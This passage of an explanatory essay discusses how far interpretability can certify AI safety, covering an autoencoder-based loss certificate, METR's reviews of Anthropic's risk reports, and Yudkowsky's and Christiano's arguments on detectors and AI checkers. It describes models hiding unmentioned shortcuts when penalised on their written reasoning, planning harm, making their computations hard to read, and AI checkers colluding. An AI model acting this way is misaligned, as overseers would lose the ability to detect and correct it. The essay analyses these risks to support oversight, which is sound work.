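Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal used a smoothing parameter of 0.5 in their own experiments, on GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B. For Llama, with the autoencoder at layer 30 and 10,000 passages, the limit breaks down like this:

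| Part of the limit | Bits |
|---|---|
| Loss with the reconstruction | 6.206 |
| Gap between original and reconstruction | 0.915 |
| Allowance for features outside the pool | 0.049 |
| Allowance for sampling | 0.748 |
| Total | about 7.92 |

The researchers count a limit as informative if it is lower than the loss from choosing tokens at random, which is 16.97 bits for Llama. All three models passed this undemanding test at the layers the researchers chose for the main comparison. But at Llama's layers 4, 8, 12 and 16, no amount of test data would have been enough for the strictest version of the certificate. With the reconstruction at layer 4, the model's most likely next token matched the original's less than 1% of the time, compared with 67% at layer 30. The researchers allowed only 64 active features, although the Llama autoencoders were designed for 192, which may partly explain the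 failure.

A low η̂ can also make coverage look more complete than it is. With a pool built from 280,000 tokens, a quarter of the Llama test passages needed a feature from outside the pool. With 2.24 million tokens, only 0.3% did. But these figures count only features in the dictionary. If the dictionary has no feature for a concept, no passage can be counted as needing one, and the omission affects the certificate only through its effect on average loss.

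Developers can put a limit on Llama's loss by measuring it directly, without the autoencoder. On the same number of passages, this gives a limit of about 5.5 bits, which Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal say is the tightest available in their setting. They use the autoencoder to find out whether its reconstruction keeps enough of the model's predictive behaviour to support any limit at all. They claim only this predictive faithfulness, and leave aside whether the features have the right meanings or reflect the model's own steps.

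The certificate's main weakness for safety is that it limits only the model's average loss. If a model behaves differently on one input in a billion, its average loss changes by at most 18.8/10⁹, or about 2 × 10⁻⁸ bits. Shrinking the sampling terms to that size would take about 2 × 10¹⁹ test passages. A model with a very rare but lethal behaviour would therefore get almost the same certificate as one without it.

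The lethal behaviour might not raise the loss, which measures how well the model predicts ordinary web text. Researchers could count harmful acts instead, but the 3/n rule would again limit what a clean record of trials can establish. The certificate also applies only to text like the test passages. It stayed informative when the researchers replaced 15% of the tokens at random, but not when they replaced all of them.

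### A risk that reviewers think is low

Developers have no proof of this kind when they decide whether to use their models. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic argues from several weaker pieces of evidence, including claims that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that its safeguards would be somewhat likely to contain a badly misaligned model. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

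Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment as of July 2026. But they believed this mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because the safeguards or alignment training had worked. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples left out of the public version also made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

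Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

Someone can consistently believe that a risk is low and that nobody has shown it to be low. That unproven judgment may be good enough for a model that can't do much harm. But a safety argument based on limited capabilities gets weaker as models become more capable, and the reviewers found the evidence that would have to replace it inadequate.

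METR's reviewers later had much better access. Their *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) draws on extensive non-public data, though it concerns a different danger, from AI systems that automate research and development. The reviewers again agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but they thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

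Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have not agreed on how to measure the risk that more capable AI will resist or escape human control. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to do well on those benchmarks. Cotra thinks it is hard to say with confidence how large the risk could be, even over the next few months.

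### Learning from a weaker system

In item 26 of *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky supposes that researchers can read a medium-strength system, too weak to kill everyone, and see that it is planning to do so. He argues that this wouldn't tell them how to build a strong system that has no such plan. In his view, if one laboratory refused to run the system, a competitor would destroy the world two years later, and humanity would only die "with more dignity".

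Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who founded the Alignment Research Center, published a detailed reply to Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* in June 2022. He agreed that developers have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but disagreed that they can learn little beforehand. He argued that researchers can study failures in weaker systems, try remedies and see which ones work, as engineers do in other fields. He also thought Yudkowsky was far too confident in his pessimism about interpretability, including how much researchers could come to understand and what they could do with that understanding.

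On this view, a tool that reveals plotting in a medium-strength system is useful because researchers could train many such systems in different ways and use it to find out which methods lead to plotting. They wouldn't know in advance how to build a safe system, but they could tell better attempts from worse ones.

Yudkowsky answers that the remedies may not last. He expects problems suppressed by a first patch to come back in stronger systems, and he thinks a rapid gain in capability could break many of the conditions for safety at once. This disagreement depends a lot on how much more capable each system is than the last. If the gains are small, inspectors can check at every step whether their tools and remedies still work, but if a system is far more capable than anything they have tested, they have to trust methods that nobody has tried at that level.

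The competitor in item 26 might also change course after seeing the evidence. Christiano rejected the idea that safety requires a single pivotal act, and said that convincing demonstrations of the danger are one way to reduce it. Recent events give this some support. Cotra reports that after a wave of misalignment incidents in 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic said they had slowed down reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, to improve safety. Some industry leaders also came to favour slowing AI development as a whole.

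These responses to bad news are stronger than item 26 implies. They gain time, but they don't provide the missing method for building a safe strong system. Clear evidence that a medium-strength AI was plotting would presumably also help bring about the international halt that MIRI wants.

### Training against a detector

Inspectors could avoid much of the problem in item 26 by reading the strong system itself before anyone uses it, but items 27 and 33 are reasons to doubt that they would read it correctly.

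In item 27, Yudkowsky argues that using a detector of bad thoughts in training partly produces better thoughts and partly produces bad thoughts that are harder to detect. For example, suppose a training process might produce any of 1,000 models, of which 100 are dangerous, and a detector catches 90 of the dangerous ones and never flags a safe one. If developers reject every model it flags, 910 remain, including ten dangerous ones that the detector missed.

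The share of dangerous models has fallen from 10% to about 1%, but the detector can't find any of the ten that are left. Running it on the finished model therefore provides no new information, and anyone who still assumes it detects 90% of dangerous models will be badly misled.

Ordinary training could make this worse, because it changes the weights a little at a time in whichever direction lowers the penalty, rather than choosing among finished models. Changing how the model represents a bad thought may lower the penalty as much as removing the thought, and may interfere less with whatever else training rewards. A dictionary that leaves out part of the model's activity gives training some room to do this, even if neither the developers nor the model intends it.

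Google has seen a similar effect in written reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run that accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who monitored only the written reasoning would have overestimated the improvement. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

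This is good evidence that training against a detector can make the detector less informative, but Google did not test features or any other reading of activations. Those might remain more informative, because a model can take a shortcut without writing about it but may not be able to carry out a complicated plan without representing the plan somewhere. They might also become less informative, because training can adjust activations directly, and people would find it harder to notice a changed representation than a missing sentence.

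The usual reply to item 27 is to keep some detectors out of training and use them only for inspection. In the example with 1,000 models, suppose developers hold back a second detector that also catches 90% of dangerous models. It should catch about nine of the remaining ten if it misses different models from the first, but it may catch none if both detectors rely on the same dictionary and have the same gaps.

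Developers must also avoid training against the second detector indirectly. If it raises an alarm and they retrain the model until the alarm stops, they are selecting for models that it misses. Choosing among ten training runs this way applies much less selection pressure than consulting the detector at every training step, so a held-back detector should remain useful for a while. But it becomes less informative each time developers act on its results, so they would need to record how often they do.

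This reply works around Yudkowsky's argument without disputing it, but it limits how developers can use the detector. They can use a held-back detector to discover a problem, but they have to find the cause and fix it by other means. The reply also doesn't address an AI that hides its thoughts for reasons of its own. Nanda thinks a capable AI could learn to make its computations hard for particular tools to read, though this may be harder than faking its answers.

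### Concepts that people may not share

In item 33, Yudkowsky argues that an AI doesn't think in the concepts people use. He says what is inside GPT-3 is very likely "incredibly alien", so little of it would translate into human thinking even if people could see past the numbers. If so, inspectors could see every feature and still not recognise a dangerous one.

Research since 2022 counts against the strongest form of this claim, because current models have many concepts that people can recognise and test. Claude, for example, has features for landmarks, coding errors and US states, and changing these features can change its answers in the expected ways.

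It is harder to say how much of a model these concepts account for, because people notice and publish the features they understand, and the reconstruction error has no labels. The readable features are also sometimes parts of an unfamiliar method, such as the one Claude uses to add two numbers.

These models learned mostly from human writing, which may be why so many of their concepts are familiar. Training by reward puts less pressure on a model to think in human terms, because the model gets the same reward for any method that works. A stronger system might also discover useful concepts that people don't have yet, and those would be the hardest to label. The evidence from current models therefore weakens item 33 as a claim about them, but the item could still be true of the systems that a certificate would have to cover.

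### AI systems that do the reading

People won't be able to read millions of features, so most plans for inspecting powerful models rely on other AI systems. Nanda suggests that large numbers of AI systems working as researchers could one day examine every feature in a dictionary in detail. He finds it very hard to predict what so much research would achieve, and would probably give priority to other ways of using AI to oversee AI. AI systems already help with this sort of work on a small scale. They label features and investigate the models in AuditBench, and Anthropic's risk report includes a review by Claude of the misalignment assessment.

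An AI reader might also help with alien concepts, since it could work with ideas that people don't have and translate the important ones. But people would have to judge the translations. Suppose they train a reader to answer questions about another model's thoughts, and score it on questions whose answers they already know. A reader that translates accurately would score perfectly, but so would one that has learned to predict what people would conclude. The two give different answers only when people would be wrong, which is when an accurate reader is needed most. Christiano has treated this as a central unsolved problem in his research.

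Developers would also need to know that the reader is trustworthy. They could use a weaker AI they have good reason to trust, but it might not understand the stronger one. If they use an equally strong AI, they would have to certify that AI too. Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* that sufficiently intelligent systems could coordinate by reasoning about each other's code, so an AI checker might let another AI's dangerous design through in return for a share of the gains.

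Christiano replied that developers don't have to rely on the checker's goodwill. They can have AI systems compete in training, selecting the ones that raise the most convincing objections to other systems' proposals, so a system that colluded by staying silent would lose to one that objected.

A checker's report should be easier to test when it describes a danger than when it describes none. If the checker reports that a certain group of features makes the model hide its mistakes, people can suppress those features and see whether the behaviour changes, so they don't have to trust the checker. They have no comparable experiment when the checker reports no danger. They can plant known dangers in other models and measure how many the checker catches, but they have to assume that it will do as well on a stronger model with a danger that nobody planted.
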